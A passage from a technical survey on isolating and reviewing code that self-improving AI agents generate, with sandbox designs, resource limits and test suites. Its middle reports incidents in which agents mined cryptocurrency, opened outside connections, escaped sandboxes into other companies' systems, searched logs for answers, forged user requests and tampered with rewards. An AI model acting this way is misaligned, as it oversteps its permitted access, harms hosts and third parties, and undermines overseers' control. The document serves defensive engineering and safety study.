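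The handling of API keys for paid models is another weak point. The installation guide on Mintlify tells users to put the keys in a file in the repository's main folder, but the safety page warns that the system copies the entire repository into the container. That page recommends listing the key file in `.gitignore`, which keeps it out of Git's version history but doesn't control what Docker copies. Unless a separate Docker setting excludes the file, generated code can read the keys. The agents may need access to a key anyway, since they call the models from inside the container. A low spending limit on the key would at least limit the damage.

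The documentation also advises users to run the system on a separate machine without sensitive data, start with five generations or fewer, read the diffs, and stop the run before the next generation if a diff looks dangerous. But the new code may already have run by then, because the system tests each change in the same generation. To let users read the diff in time, the system would have to pause between writing the code and running it.

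Some later agents make it harder to add a pause for human review. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a programming task. An operator who wanted to read each change first would have to interrupt the task every time.

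## Training runs in which generated code exhausted or misused resources

The damage to host computers in the earlier examples is mostly hypothetical. Recorded cases come from ordinary reinforcement learning and from tests of models. None of the agents was an open-ended learning agent like Voyager. They worked on prepared tasks and did not build a skill library, but they did write code that software ran automatically, often many thousands of times.

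### A list of every six-character string

In *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges* (2025), Muzsai, Imolai and Lukács trained the 8B Llama 3.1 model on "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the solver must recover hidden text from badly encrypted data. In each attempt at a puzzle, the model could send up to four Python programs to a server, which ran them and returned the output. The model made 32 attempts at each training step, so a run of 250 steps could execute up to 32,000 programs.

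One program tried to put every six-character ASCII string into a list. The server ran it without any check, and the container ran out of memory and crashed.

ASCII, the basic character set for English text, has 95 printable characters, so there are 95⁶ possible six-character strings, or about 7.35 × 10¹¹. At six bytes each, they would take up at least 4.4 terabytes. Python also stores several dozen bytes of bookkeeping for each string in a list, so the total would be roughly ten times higher.

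Trying every possibility is a standard way to break weak encryption, and the same program would have worked for shorter strings. A list of all three-character strings would have 857,375 entries and fit into about 50 megabytes. Testing the six-character strings one at a time would have needed almost no memory, but it would have taken about 20 hours at ten million strings a second.

The crash probably had little to do with what the model learned in training, because Muzsai and colleagues saw similar crashes when testing models they had not trained. Hints about the puzzles often led smaller models to try every possibility, while GPT-4.1 used them more efficiently. More capable models may therefore make this mistake less often, though they also tend to get harder tasks.

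The model earned 1 point for the right answer and 0.5 for code that ran without an error. A program that crashed its own container presumably earned no points, so the crash was not reward hacking either. A weakness of the second reward is that it goes to any program that finishes without an error, regardless of how much memory it uses. The share of programs that ran without an error rose from about 39% to 56%, mostly in the first 30 steps, while the share of solved puzzles rose more gradually, from 10% to 30%.

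Muzsai and colleagues recommend running such code in strict containers with time limits, memory limits and a list of permitted instructions. The memory limit addresses this crash most directly. A time limit would help only if it took effect before the memory ran out, and restricting instructions would probably not have helped, because the program needed only basic features such as a list. They also warn that an agent with network tools could accidentally overload a website, although their own agents never tried to contact outside addresses.

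The paper calls its execution environment "secure", and in one sense it was, because the reported failure did not spread beyond the container. The paper does not state how much memory the container could use. Without a limit, the container could have slowed or stopped other programs on the same host before it crashed.

### ROME and the cryptocurrency mining

In March 2026, several news outlets reported that an AI agent had tried to mine cryptocurrency during its training. The story came from a short passage in *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report by an Alibaba-affiliated team on ROME, a model for programming and other computer work. ROME has 30 billion parameters, according to The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say*.

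ROME's developers trained it partly by reinforcement learning on tasks where it could run commands and code. Their sandbox manager, ROCK, gives each task its own sandbox. They say ROCK also restricts each sandbox's network access to limit what a misbehaving agent can do.

The first warning came from outside the training system, when Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers early one morning. Some of the traffic looked like attempts to reach other machines on the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a wrong network setting or an outside attacker, but the violations kept returning at irregular intervals over several runs.

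The team then compared the times of the alerts with its training records. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with particular episodes in which the agent was running code, and the logs recorded the agent starting the actions that led to it. In the most serious case, the agent opened a connection from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address, which could have let someone outside bypass the firewall. The team also found that the agent had used graphics processors meant for training to mine cryptocurrency.

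According to the team, no prompt asked for any of this and the tasks didn't require it. The team attributes the behaviour to reinforcement learning and calls the events "instrumental side effects" of letting the agent use tools. An instrumental action is one an agent takes because it helps with some other goal. Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) connected the story with an older worry among safety researchers that powerful AI systems will pursue certain intermediate goals, typically money and computing power, whatever their final goal is.

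The match between alerts and episodes is good evidence that the agent's actions led to the traffic, but it doesn't explain why the agent took them. Mining cryptocurrency would not normally improve the score on a programming task, and the team doesn't explain how it could have raised the reward. The model may have imitated something in its training data, which included about a million GitHub repositories. Or the agent may have installed a package in which criminals had hidden mining software. That would also fit the evidence, since the logs would record the agent starting the installation before the traffic began.

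Outsiders cannot decide between these explanations because the team's account of the incident includes no logs, dates or count of the episodes. The team also doesn't explain how code in a task's sandbox reached processors assigned to training, or say whether ROCK's network rules were in force at the time. The model's identity is slightly uncertain too, because the passage refers only to "the agent" and appears in a section on preparing training data, for which the team also ran other models. Reporters took the agent to be ROME, which fits the references to reinforcement learning. Alibaba and the lead researchers did not respond to requests for comment, according to MEXC's *The AI That Went Rogue*, a repost of a cryptocurrency news story.

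The team responded mainly by changing the model's training data. It collected risky scenarios and built a system that plants hazards in ordinary tasks. In a code-editing task, for example, altering a protected system file might look like a convenient shortcut to the agent. The team then generated examples of safe behaviour in such tasks for use in later training. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) reported that the researchers also added tighter restrictions. The team's own account doesn't mention new network rules or give figures on whether the behaviour became rarer.

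Safety training may make an agent more careful, but it doesn't block the network route the agent used. The agent could reach an outside address only because some setting let the traffic out, so the team's first suspicion, a wrong network setting, may also have been correct.

### Pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

The mid-2026 incidents involved much more capable models and sometimes affected other organisations' computers. In July, OpenAI agents escaped their sandbox during an evaluation and broke into Hugging Face's systems. In September, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, a model in an OpenAI training run reached the live internet through a faulty network setting. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to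 real systems during evaluations.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that after the July incident, OpenAI paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It later restored a more limited way to run code, and assessed workloads individually before letting them resume. For two weeks, OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. In mid-August, its largest planned training run was still on hold, and many other workloads were waiting for safer environments.

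The September incident led to another pause, in which OpenAI stopped training its most capable models, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

OpenAI also expanded its automatic monitoring, which required additional computing power estimated at 20% of what the monitored models use. It tested the new system by replaying the recorded activity from July. The system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents had left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, since the engineers already knew about the incident when they ran the test. The September incident was a better test because nobody had planned it. The monitor flagged that breach within 15 minutes, which is quick for an investigation but long enough for a program to send a lot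 of data. A person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

Anthropic focused more on the training environments. After its July disclosure, it paused the riskier ones for several weeks while it built a classifier to detect attempts to escape. Some still needed human review at the end of August. Anthropic adjusted the classifier so that training would not reward the model for evading it, a precaution that Absolute Zero's module filter lacks.

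Anthropic had found many faulty environments before these incidents. By spring 2026, it was producing environments faster than it could check them. In April, it froze all changes to them for about a month and rebuilt its review process. It flagged over 10% of the environments in use for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and wrong settings, and reinstated them only after repairs. The new process still missed some faulty environments, in some cases because human reviewers dismissed a correct warning from the automatic monitor as a false alarm.

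Anthropic deliberately trained a large model on 80 environments open to reward hacking to find out what faulty environments can do. It then tested the model in simulated incidents, in which another language model made up the result of every tool call. The trained model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack other simulated systems, and it would tamper with its own reward. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less.

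The comparison with the model's earlier version makes it likely that the 80 environments caused the change. It is less clear whether faulty environments also contributed to the real incidents, and Anthropic only hypothesizes that they did. The experiment used only faulty environments, whereas they are a minority in a normal training run.

### Safety cases before training

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to justify any frontier reinforcement learning run with structured safety documentation before it goes ahead. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases.

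*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already proposed that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop, and it counted training as part of development. The incidents gave developers a practical reason to do this, because in September the model reached the internet before anyone had decided whether to release it.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by the Chinese journalist 卜, describes OpenAI's guidelines for safe AI training in detail. The safety case for a training run should cover how training avoids rewarding bad behaviour, how the sandbox and surrounding infrastructure contain the model, and how monitoring works. Another member of staff then looks for gaps and writes a dissenting report, which the training team must answer. Several senior people, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, review the outcome, and each can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges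 an urgent alert in time, the run pauses automatically. After a serious incident, OpenAI would publish its findings.

Under the guidelines, developers should also keep agents' transcripts in a form that nobody can alter, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*. An outside auditor could use such records to examine an explanation such as the ROME team's. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that OpenAI has published an independent review of the July incident by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and that Anthropic plans to commission one. ROME's developers have not published a comparable review.

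In September, OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be hard. By November, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed them among the processes OpenAI had introduced. It also said that frontier training should have no live internet access and that the July incident showed why sandboxing alone was not enough. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release.

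These are OpenAI's own rules and its executives hold the veto, so much depends on whether they use it when a delay is expensive. thezvi doubts that the guidelines would be enough but considers them far better than existing practice if OpenAI carries them out fully. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary from December, describes another proposal, under which several laboratories would have to demonstrate their safeguards before passing agreed capability limits, which the proposal does not specify.

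### What carries over to open-ended learning agents

The memory crash could happen in almost the same way in an open-ended learning agent, because it required only a model that writes code and a server that runs the code without limits. The Llama model in the study was also small and had no special knowledge of attacks. Anyone who runs Voyager, OMNI-EPIC or Absolute Zero long enough should expect a similar mistake.

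The ROME case applies most closely to self-editing agents. A Darwin Gödel Machine agent also has a command shell and runs for days on rented or expensive computers. Its language model doesn't change, so reinforcement learning could not teach it to mine cryptocurrency. But if one agent's code did something similar and the agent still scored well, its descendants could inherit that code.

Whatever the cause of the problem, the ROME team was alerted to it by a firewall rather than by the training curves. The scorers in Voyager and OMNI-EPIC would also miss such network traffic. A large cloud company has a monitored firewall and staff it can call in early in the morning, but a student running Voyager on a laptop probably has neither and might not notice the problem.

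Anthropic's experiment is most relevant to systems that train a model on environments written by a model. A flawed OMNI-EPIC environment, such as the one that rewards touching a wall, teaches a robot only a bad driving habit. A language model trained on many such environments might become more willing to cheat in general, as Anthropic's model did. This could not happen to Voyager's GPT-4, because its weights never change.

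The rate of serious incidents at frontier laboratories is a poor guide to the rate that would occur in Minecraft. The models in Anthropic's July incidents were running without their usual safeguards on cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic points out that such evaluations favour persistence and creative ways around obstacles, which a Minecraft task such as collecting three oak logs does not. This difference would shrink if a current frontier model were put into an old agent design and given open-ended tasks on a networked computer.

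The remedies also carry over to open-ended learning agents less easily than the mistakes do. Anthropic could freeze its environments for a month and recertify every one it repaired, because the collection existed before the next training run. An open-ended learning agent writes new environments during the run, so a freeze would stop the learning. A safety case for such an agent would have to show that the sandbox can contain any program the model writes and that faulty programs are unlikely to get into the archive, rather than rely on a list of approved environments.

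Faults may be easier to trace in open-ended systems. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, OpenAI's guidelines say developers should identify every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating data or grading answers, so that they can remove its influence. Once a model has learned from bad data, developers may have to go back to an earlier version. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training on one model after finding signs of reward hacking. In an open-ended system, by contrast, a faulty skill is a separate file, so an operator who has kept its lineage can delete it along with any skills that call it or contain code copied from it.

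## Isolating generated skills and environments

Deleting a faulty skill doesn't undo any damage it has already done to the host. A sandbox can prevent much of that damage, but only if the operator sets it up before the first program runs.

Sandboxes differ mainly in how much of the host they share with the generated code. The most important shared part is usually the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls files, memory and devices. Programs access these resources through system calls. A sandbox can restrict the calls, handle them itself, or give the program its own kernel.

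### From language rules to virtual machines

Restrictions inside the language, such as Absolute Zero's list of forbidden modules, are the weakest layer because the generated code still shares the memory and permissions of the process that runs it. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, rates one agent's isolation as "None" because it relies on permission rules and analysis of each command's text. Such rules add almost no overhead and can give the model an early error when it uses the wrong function, but they don't restrict the compiled code inside a physics simulator.

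A separate process with limits is a real boundary, because the kernel enforces the limits whatever language the program uses. The operator can cap the process's memory and choose which files and network ports it may open. *Sandlock* (2026) describes a tool that does this without administrator rights. In a preliminary evaluation, it added about 5 milliseconds to the start of a trivial command, while Docker was roughly 44 times slower. It also passed all ten checks that its rules held.

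A container gives its programs a separate view of the file system, processes and network, but they still use the host's kernel. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a guide to securing agents on the container-management system Kubernetes, warns that a single kernel flaw is enough to let a program escape. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) compared five sandbox products and found that the ordinary container reported the same kernel version as the host, so a published flaw in that version also threatens the container.

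Sharing a kernel also makes accidents worse. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the platform on which the Chinese company DeepSeek trains and tests its agents. One agent's ordinary text search of the whole file system triggered a bug that crashed the kernel. DeepSeek runs its containers inside virtual machines, so a crash like this should not reach the physical machine's kernel.

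Containers remain popular because they add little overhead. According to *Docker Containers vs. Virtual Machines* (2026), programs that mostly calculate often run at nearly full speed in them. Containers also work well with graphics processors, although programs that use these processors rely on the host's graphics driver as well as its kernel.

gVisor puts a second kernel, itself an ordinary program, between the container and the host. It handles the container's system calls and needs only a limited set of the host's own. Programs that make many system calls run more slowly as a result. A physics simulation spends most of its time calculating, so it should lose less. gVisor can forward requests to some Nvidia graphics drivers, but this brings the driver back within the program's reach.

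A small virtual machine, or microVM, gives the generated code its own complete kernel. To reach the host, the code would have to break out of the program that runs the virtual machine. Firecracker is a widely used program of this kind. *SideKernel* (2026) notes that Amazon uses it for two of its cloud services, and that E2B, the service Absolute Zero's developers recommend, uses it too. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that E2B starts in under 200 milliseconds. The larger drawback of microVMs is their memory use. DeepSeek has run at least 3,200 containers on one machine without trouble, but reports running only 800 microVMs. It runs short graphics-processor jobs in containers.

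WebAssembly is harder to place in this order. It is a format for compiled programs that run in a very small virtual machine inside an ordinary process. *Abstraction of Trusted Execution Environments as the Missing Layer* (2025) describes it as nearly as fast as native code, with strict memory safety. A WebAssembly program can call only the outside functions that the operator passes in, but a bug in the virtual machine could expose the surrounding process.

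WebAssembly suits a JavaScript skill because the operator could compile a small JavaScript interpreter to it and pass in `mineBlock` and the other game functions, but no functions for opening files. *A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models* (2025) says that WebAssembly engines can also run code deterministically, which would help with puzzles like Absolute Zero's. A physics simulator is a worse fit because someone would have to recompile all its native code.

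| Layer | Shared with the host | Main cost | JavaScript skill | Native physics simulator | Training on graphics processors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language rules | Process, permissions, kernel | Almost none | Only as an extra layer | No | No |
| Limited process | Kernel | A few milliseconds to start | Yes | Yes | Yes, with the driver exposed |
| Container | Kernel | Slower start | Yes | Yes | Yes, with the driver exposed |
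| gVisor | A limited part of the kernel | Slower system calls | Yes | Yes | On some cards |
| MicroVM | Hardware and the program that runs the virtual machine | Memory | Yes | Yes | Usually impractical |
| WebAssembly | The surrounding process | Recompiling | Yes, through a few functions | With much work | No |

The order is only approximate. *SideKernel* considers containers weaker than microVMs, but says that how microVMs compare with a process under strict kernel rules depends on the attack. Andronchik and Lokhmakov decline to combine their measurements into one ranking. They also found that some products kept using an old version of their isolation software for more than 471 days while others updated at once, so a well-maintained container could be safer than a neglected microVM.

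A container with firm limits is probably enough for ordinary mistakes in Minecraft skills or robot tasks. gVisor or a microVM is worth the overhead if the model is highly capable, reads text from strangers, or runs on a machine with valuable data.

### A design for a loop like OMNI-EPIC

In OMNI-EPIC, the program that calls the language models needs an API key and an internet connection, and the robot's neural network needs graphics cards. The generated environment needs none of these. PyBullet can calculate the physics and draw the robot's small camera images on an ordinary processor.

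An operator can therefore separate them like this:

| Place | What runs there | What it can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | Fixed code that calls the models and manages the archive | Model services, API keys, the archive |
| Environment sandbox | The generated class and PyBullet | The learner, through one local connection |
| Learner | DreamerV3, which trains the robot's network | Graphics cards, saved networks, the environment connection |
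| Scorer sandbox | The generated success check | The record of one attempt |

The controller treats generated code as text and never imports it, because importing a Python file runs part of it. The controller sends the text to a new environment sandbox, where a short human-written program loads the class and accepts requests to reset the world or take a step.

At each step, the learner sends a whole number from 0 to 5 to choose one of the robot's six actions. It receives a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels, the robot's joint positions and speeds, a reward, and a signal if the attempt has ended. Each image takes up 12,288 bytes, so two million steps produce about 25 gigabytes of images. Over an hour of training, that is roughly 7 megabytes a second, which a local connection can easily carry. If each exchange takes a tenth of a millisecond, the separation adds a little over three minutes to that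 hour.

These values should pass between the environment and the learner as plain numbers in a fixed layout. Pickle, Python's usual format for saving objects, can run code when the data is loaded, so an environment that sent pickled objects could run its own code in the learner. The learner should also reject images of the wrong size and rewards that are not ordinary numbers, because a single invalid reward can spread through the network and ruin it. OMNI-EPIC's prompt requires rewards between −10 and 10, and checking for that range would have caught the 100 points a step in Task 76.

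The scorer needs more care because the model also writes the success check. If the check ran in the same process as the environment, the environment's code could alter the data the check reads. PyBullet can run as a separate process, where fixed code can record the objects' positions and contacts. The generated check then runs on this record in its own sandbox and returns only true or false. This keeps the record out of reach of the environment's code, a precaution that the missing markers in the Darwin Gödel Machine suggest is needed.

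With this change, the prompt would have to ask for checks that read a record instead of querying the simulator. The environment code could still move the robot straight to its goal, because environments legitimately move robots when they reset, but the record would at least show the jump.

The model also needs error messages from the environment sandbox to repair its code. The controller should cut these messages to a fixed length. In one of DeepSeek's sandboxes, an agent started a command that printed text endlessly, and the platform stored tens of gigabytes of output. A disk limit inside the sandbox would not have helped if the platform stored the output elsewhere.

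### Network, packages, credentials and limits

The environment sandbox should have no outbound network access, because a complete block is easier to get right than a list of exceptions. DeepSeek has to allow exceptions because its agents work on real software. It separates its training servers from the sandboxes, with one gateway between them, and gives each sandbox a list of permitted destinations that can change from one stage of a task to the next.

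Agents can misuse even approved network destinations. DeepSeek's agents used package services to look for existing solutions to their programming tasks, for instance by installing newer releases that already contained the feature they were supposed to write.

The operator should therefore install packages before the run. For OMNI-EPIC, these are mainly NumPy, PyBullet and the ready-made robot class. If generated code needs another package, the controller can record the request, and a person can decide whether to add it to the next version of the sandbox. DeepSeek stores each set of files as a separate read-only layer, so adding a tool doesn't require rebuilding every environment.

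The system sends writes to a temporary layer above these files and deletes that layer with the sandbox. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* recommends a similar arrangement. Its example also runs the code as an ordinary user, withholds the credentials that would let the code control Kubernetes, and identifies the prebuilt files by a cryptographic hash so nobody can replace them unnoticed.

API keys stay in the controller. A self-editing agent like those in the Darwin Gödel Machine has to call a language model, but it can do so without the key by sending its requests to a relay outside the sandbox. The relay adds the key, tracks the cost and blocks further calls once the agent has spent its budget.

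The remaining limits depend on the tasks. Reasonable starting values for OMNI-EPIC might be:

- 4 gigabytes of memory. The giant lava lake would exceed this as soon as PyBullet made its own copy of the surface.
- 32 processes, which leaves room for the simulator but stops a program that keeps starting copies of itself.
- 1 gigabyte of disk space, which would stop an environment that saves a picture at every step.
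- Ten minutes for each test run, and two hours for training.

Software outside the sandbox has to enforce the time limit, because a timer inside Python may never run if the program is stuck in PyBullet's compiled code. The same software should report to the controller why it stopped a program. If the model learns that its program ran out of memory, it can try making the lava lake smaller, but it wouldn't know what to fix if the process ended without an explanation.

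### The time budget

With five attempts at each task and ten minutes for each attempt, 200 tasks can use at most

5 × 10 × 200 = 10,000 minutes, or about 167 hours.

The real figure should be far lower, since most errors appear within seconds and only a program that hangs runs for the full ten minutes. A one-minute limit would cut the maximum to under 17 hours but might reject large worlds that are slow to build. For comparison, training a robot on all 200 tasks at an hour each would take 200 hours, or 400 if every task needed the one permitted revision.

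The calculation holds only if the operator counts every task the model proposes. In their long run, Faldor and colleagues did not count tasks whose code never worked. A system that does the same could test broken programs indefinitely without reaching its limit. The controller therefore needs a cap on total time or total proposals as well as the limit on each attempt.

### One sandbox per program or one per session

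A sandbox can be deleted after running one program, or stay open while an agent runs many. Keeping it open saves startup time and preserves work the agent needs. For example, a coding agent doesn't have to reinstall a project's packages before every command.

But an open sandbox also carries unwanted state from one program to the next, including files, changed packages, altered settings, objects in memory and background processes such as the forgotten timer in Voyager. In a PyBullet process, a box from one task might remain in the world of the next.

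State left by an earlier run can also make faulty code look correct. Suppose the first version of an environment saves a terrain map to disk and then crashes. The model's second version loads that map and works, so the system adds it to the archive. When the system later runs it in a clean sandbox, the map is missing and the program fails. OMNI-EPIC should therefore use a new sandbox for every repair attempt as well as for every task.

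Startup time adds up when a system runs many programs that each take much less time than training a robot. A full Absolute Zero run could execute about 320,000 programs from its proposer and solver. At 200 milliseconds each, starting a new microVM for every program would take about 18 hours in total, though many machines could share the work. Starting a new restricted process for each program instead, at *Sandlock*'s 5 milliseconds, would add less than half an hour. A sensible compromise is to start a new process for each puzzle inside a container or microVM that the system replaces regularly.

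*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes another way to save time, by keeping a pool of containers ready for short, independent jobs. Huang and colleagues describe the cleanup after each job as "best-effort", so something from a job may occasionally remain. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* also recommends ready-made pools, but says the system should discard each sandbox when its session ends.

Voyager falls between these cases because its Minecraft world has to persist. The operator can keep the game and the character's connection running, and run each skill in a separate, new JavaScript process that can only send game commands. The forgotten timer would then stop when the skill's process ended. In *AgentBay* (2025), Piao, Min and colleagues recommend separate sandboxes with fixed quotas for training in games like Minecraft, because thousands of trials can crash the game, leak memory or destabilise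 the host. Their service, which Alibaba Cloud sells, gives each session its own virtual machine and destroys the machine afterwards.

Snapshots offer some of the speed of an open sandbox without carrying over data from earlier programs. The operator prepares a clean environment once, saves its state and starts every program from that copy. DeepSeek lets agents build training environments in this way, and first removes leftover data so that the environments don't contain the answers. Otherwise, every copy made from the snapshot would contain the same leftover data.

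### Testing the walls

A typing error in a network rule, or an update that restores a default, can weaken a sandbox without visibly changing the training run. In *SandboxEval*, Rabin, Hostetler and colleagues (2025) therefore wrote 51 small Python tests that check what untrusted code can do in a given sandbox. They ran the tests on Dyff, an open-source platform for evaluating AI systems.

| What the tests try to do | Tests | Result on Dyff |
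|---|---|---|
| Read details of the system | 10 | Seven kinds of detail available; sensors, other users and other processes hidden |
| Explore directories | 6 | Possible, within the container |
| Read file ownership, permissions and attributes | 3 | Possible |
| Change the structure, contents or permissions of files | 17 | Writing possible in two system directories |
| Contact outside services | 8 | All denied |
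| Carry out dangerous operations, such as using up resources or shutting down the system | 7 | All denied |

Dyff's settings resemble the design above. It runs untrusted code in gVisor as an ordinary user, blocks nearly all network traffic, limits time and resources, and supplies data as read-only copies. Rabin and colleagues concluded that Dyff was largely ready to run untrusted code. But the tests also found keys and network addresses in environment variables, the named settings that a program receives when it starts. The developers then reviewed whether the container needed them. Strong isolation software could not have prevented this exposure, because the operator had passed the values to the container.

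On a research laptop, the tests of outside communication succeeded, and so did the attempts to restart or shut down the machine. People who follow Voyager's installation guide run generated skills on a very similar machine.

The results are better evidence about Dyff's settings than about how well gVisor resists a skilled attacker. To avoid damage, Rabin and colleagues replaced many risky tests with harmless substitutes. For example, they checked whether the code had permission to change a file, and they treated a blocked network as a sign that sending many requests would fail. They acknowledge that these substitutes don't guarantee the outcome of the real operation. They also tested only one platform, and the suite doesn't cover every kind of attack.

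An OMNI-EPIC operator would benefit from running the suite before the first task and after every change of settings. A few extra tests should cover the rules specific to this design. One harmless program could exceed the memory cap, another could return a reward of the wrong type, and a third could leave a process running to test whether it ends when the sandbox is removed.

Passing such tests once is not enough, as DeepSeek's experience shows. Its agents looked for answers in the platform's log files and tried to forge requests from the user. After DeepSeek restricted access to files and internal connections, one agent tried to get around the new rules and corrupted the file system, which shut down. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that accidental crashes and attempts at reward hacking were frequent during training. Huang and colleagues describe their access controls as a partial solution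 and keep tightening them as the models change, but they don't report how many attempts the controls stopped.

### Hiding the simulator from coding agents

Merler, Li and colleagues (September 2026) isolated coding agents to keep them away from a simulator's source code. In *Coding Agents for Generalized Task and Motion Planning Problems*, they asked the agents to write programs that control simulated robots in 28 environments, with tasks such as packing objects and sweeping cubes into a drawer. Each agent had a budget of $20 to experiment and write one program. The researchers then froze the program and tested it on 100 new versions of the task.

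The agents worked in a Docker container with its own file system and no network access, while the simulator ran on a server outside it. A small client program let the agents reset the world, take a step or request an image, but they could not open the simulator's code. OMNI-EPIC needs the same narrow connection, but with the simulated world inside the sandbox, because in that system the world is the untrusted part.

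Merler and colleagues red-teamed the container, deliberately trying to break their own rules. They tried to read the environment's source code, import forbidden libraries, and reach the host or the network. They also chose the final test versions at random and confirmed afterwards that no agent had practised on them. This last check is easy to copy and protects the result even if an agent finds an unexpected route to the simulator.

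In a second setting, the researchers put the source code inside the container for two of the agents. The table gives these agents' average success rates and the time their programs took to choose an action. The times cover only the 15 environments where both agents wrote at least one perfect program in each setting.

| Agent's model | Success without source | Success with source | Time per action without source | Time per action with source |
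|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 74% | 84% | 11.7 ms | 42.5 ms |
| GPT-6 Astra | 86% | 95% | 1.3 ms | 50.4 ms |

Without the source, the agents learned about the world by experimenting. One moved a robot arm holding a cube and used the cube's position to correct its model of the arm, reducing the model's error from 38.9 to 1.8 millimetres. Sometimes the agents misunderstood the goal. In a sorting task, Astra's programs assigned cubes to bins by their order in a list, which worked with four cubes but failed with twenty. With the source, the programs could read the right bin for each cube, and success rose from 43% to 95%.

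Agents with the simulator's source code also reused parts of it in their programs, for example to plan movements or detect collisions. This reuse explains much of the extra time per action. Programs written without the source had to be self-contained, which would make them easier to store as skills and run elsewhere.

The agents worked in a container both times, so the difference of about ten percentage points comes from hiding information from them. An operator can reduce this difference by describing the goal more precisely without revealing the code. Hiding the code matters most when it contains the success check, because an agent that can read the check can write a program that passes it without doing the task.

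### What still gets through

None of these measures corrects a wrong reward or success check. In OMNI-EPIC's Task 19, even with an accurate record, the separate scorer would still measure the robot's distance from the target instead of the cube's. Tasks can also be dull, impossible or misleading even when their code stays within every limit.

Harm can also come through the permitted connections. An environment has to send images to the learner, and the correct route in a generated maze might happen to be green. The learner's checks would accept the images because they have the right size and format. The robot would then learn to follow the green floor and pass the maze's success check, but it would fail in a maze without green floors.

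Other connections pose more serious risks. A self-editing agent can waste its whole allowance on calls through the model relay, or send private text through it. A Minecraft skill can use the game connection to give the agent a diamond. Blocking these connections would stop the agent from working, so the operator has to limit and monitor what passes through them.

Destroying the sandbox removes the files and processes a program left behind, but the program remains in the archive and may run again in the next sandbox.

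## Reviewing code before it is stored and reused

A fault in a stored program can do harm repeatedly, because later programs can call or copy it. Admission review is the set of checks that generated code must pass before the system stores it for reuse. In Voyager, the only check is the judge's verdict.

In *When Self-Evolution Backfires*, Shang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested a system that stores everything. Its agent worked on Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-shell tasks. After each of five rounds, a language model turned the agent's attempts into short written skills, which were then added to the agent's prompt. The agent solved 48% of tasks in the first round and 62% in the third, when it had 105 skills. By the fifth round it had 179 skills and solved only 50%.

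The model had its old skills in its prompt when it wrote new ones, so it could repeat a mistake from an old skill without recording the source. One faulty skill, about conflicts in the version-control program Git, led to two more faulty skills about merging and rebasing. The researchers removed the original but not the other two, and the agent kept failing 4 of 7 Git tasks.

These skills were advice in English rather than programs, and the harm was a lower success rate. The results are uncertain because, with 50 tasks, the confidence intervals are about 30 percentage points wide. But models also copy code from examples. *EVOMAL* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) found that coding agents copied hostile code from stored skills into new ones, that the copies could outlast the original, and that scanners did not detect them reliably.

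### Scanning the text and recording a trial run

The check that takes the least computation is a static scan, which searches a program's text without running it. *CodeV* (Hou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses one while training a model that answers questions about pictures by writing Python, for instance to enlarge part of a photograph. Before a program runs, the scan looks for dangerous file operations, such as deleting, moving or renaming files, and blocks the program if it finds any. The sandbox also keeps files in a controlled workspace and enforces a strict time limit. CodeV uses the scan to protect individual runs, but an operator could also use it to check programs before adding them to a skill library.

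A scan for all file operations would catch the Voyager skill with the forgotten timer, because the line that writes the log is visible in the code. A scan only for deleting, moving and renaming would miss that skill, as well as a program that destroys a file by overwriting it. Like Absolute Zero's list of forbidden modules, a scan works best against routine mistakes that somebody has anticipated.

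A trial run can reveal effects that nobody listed. The operator runs the new program in a sandbox and records which files it opens, which connections it attempts, how much memory it uses and what is still running when it finishes. For the timer skill, the record would show repeated writes to a log and a timer still running after the task ended. Most of these systems already run new code before storing it, so recording adds little work. *TRUSS* (2026) describes a system that uses violations found in such runs to revise a generated skill before it enters the repository.

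The record covers only what happened during the trial. If a program misbehaves in 1% of runs, ten trials have about a 10% chance of revealing it. An Absolute Zero puzzle that runs safely on ten numbers but exhausts memory on ten billion would pass every trial with small inputs. Trials should include unusually large and malformed inputs, and the sandbox's limits have to stay in place after the program is stored.

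### Testing behaviour against the task description

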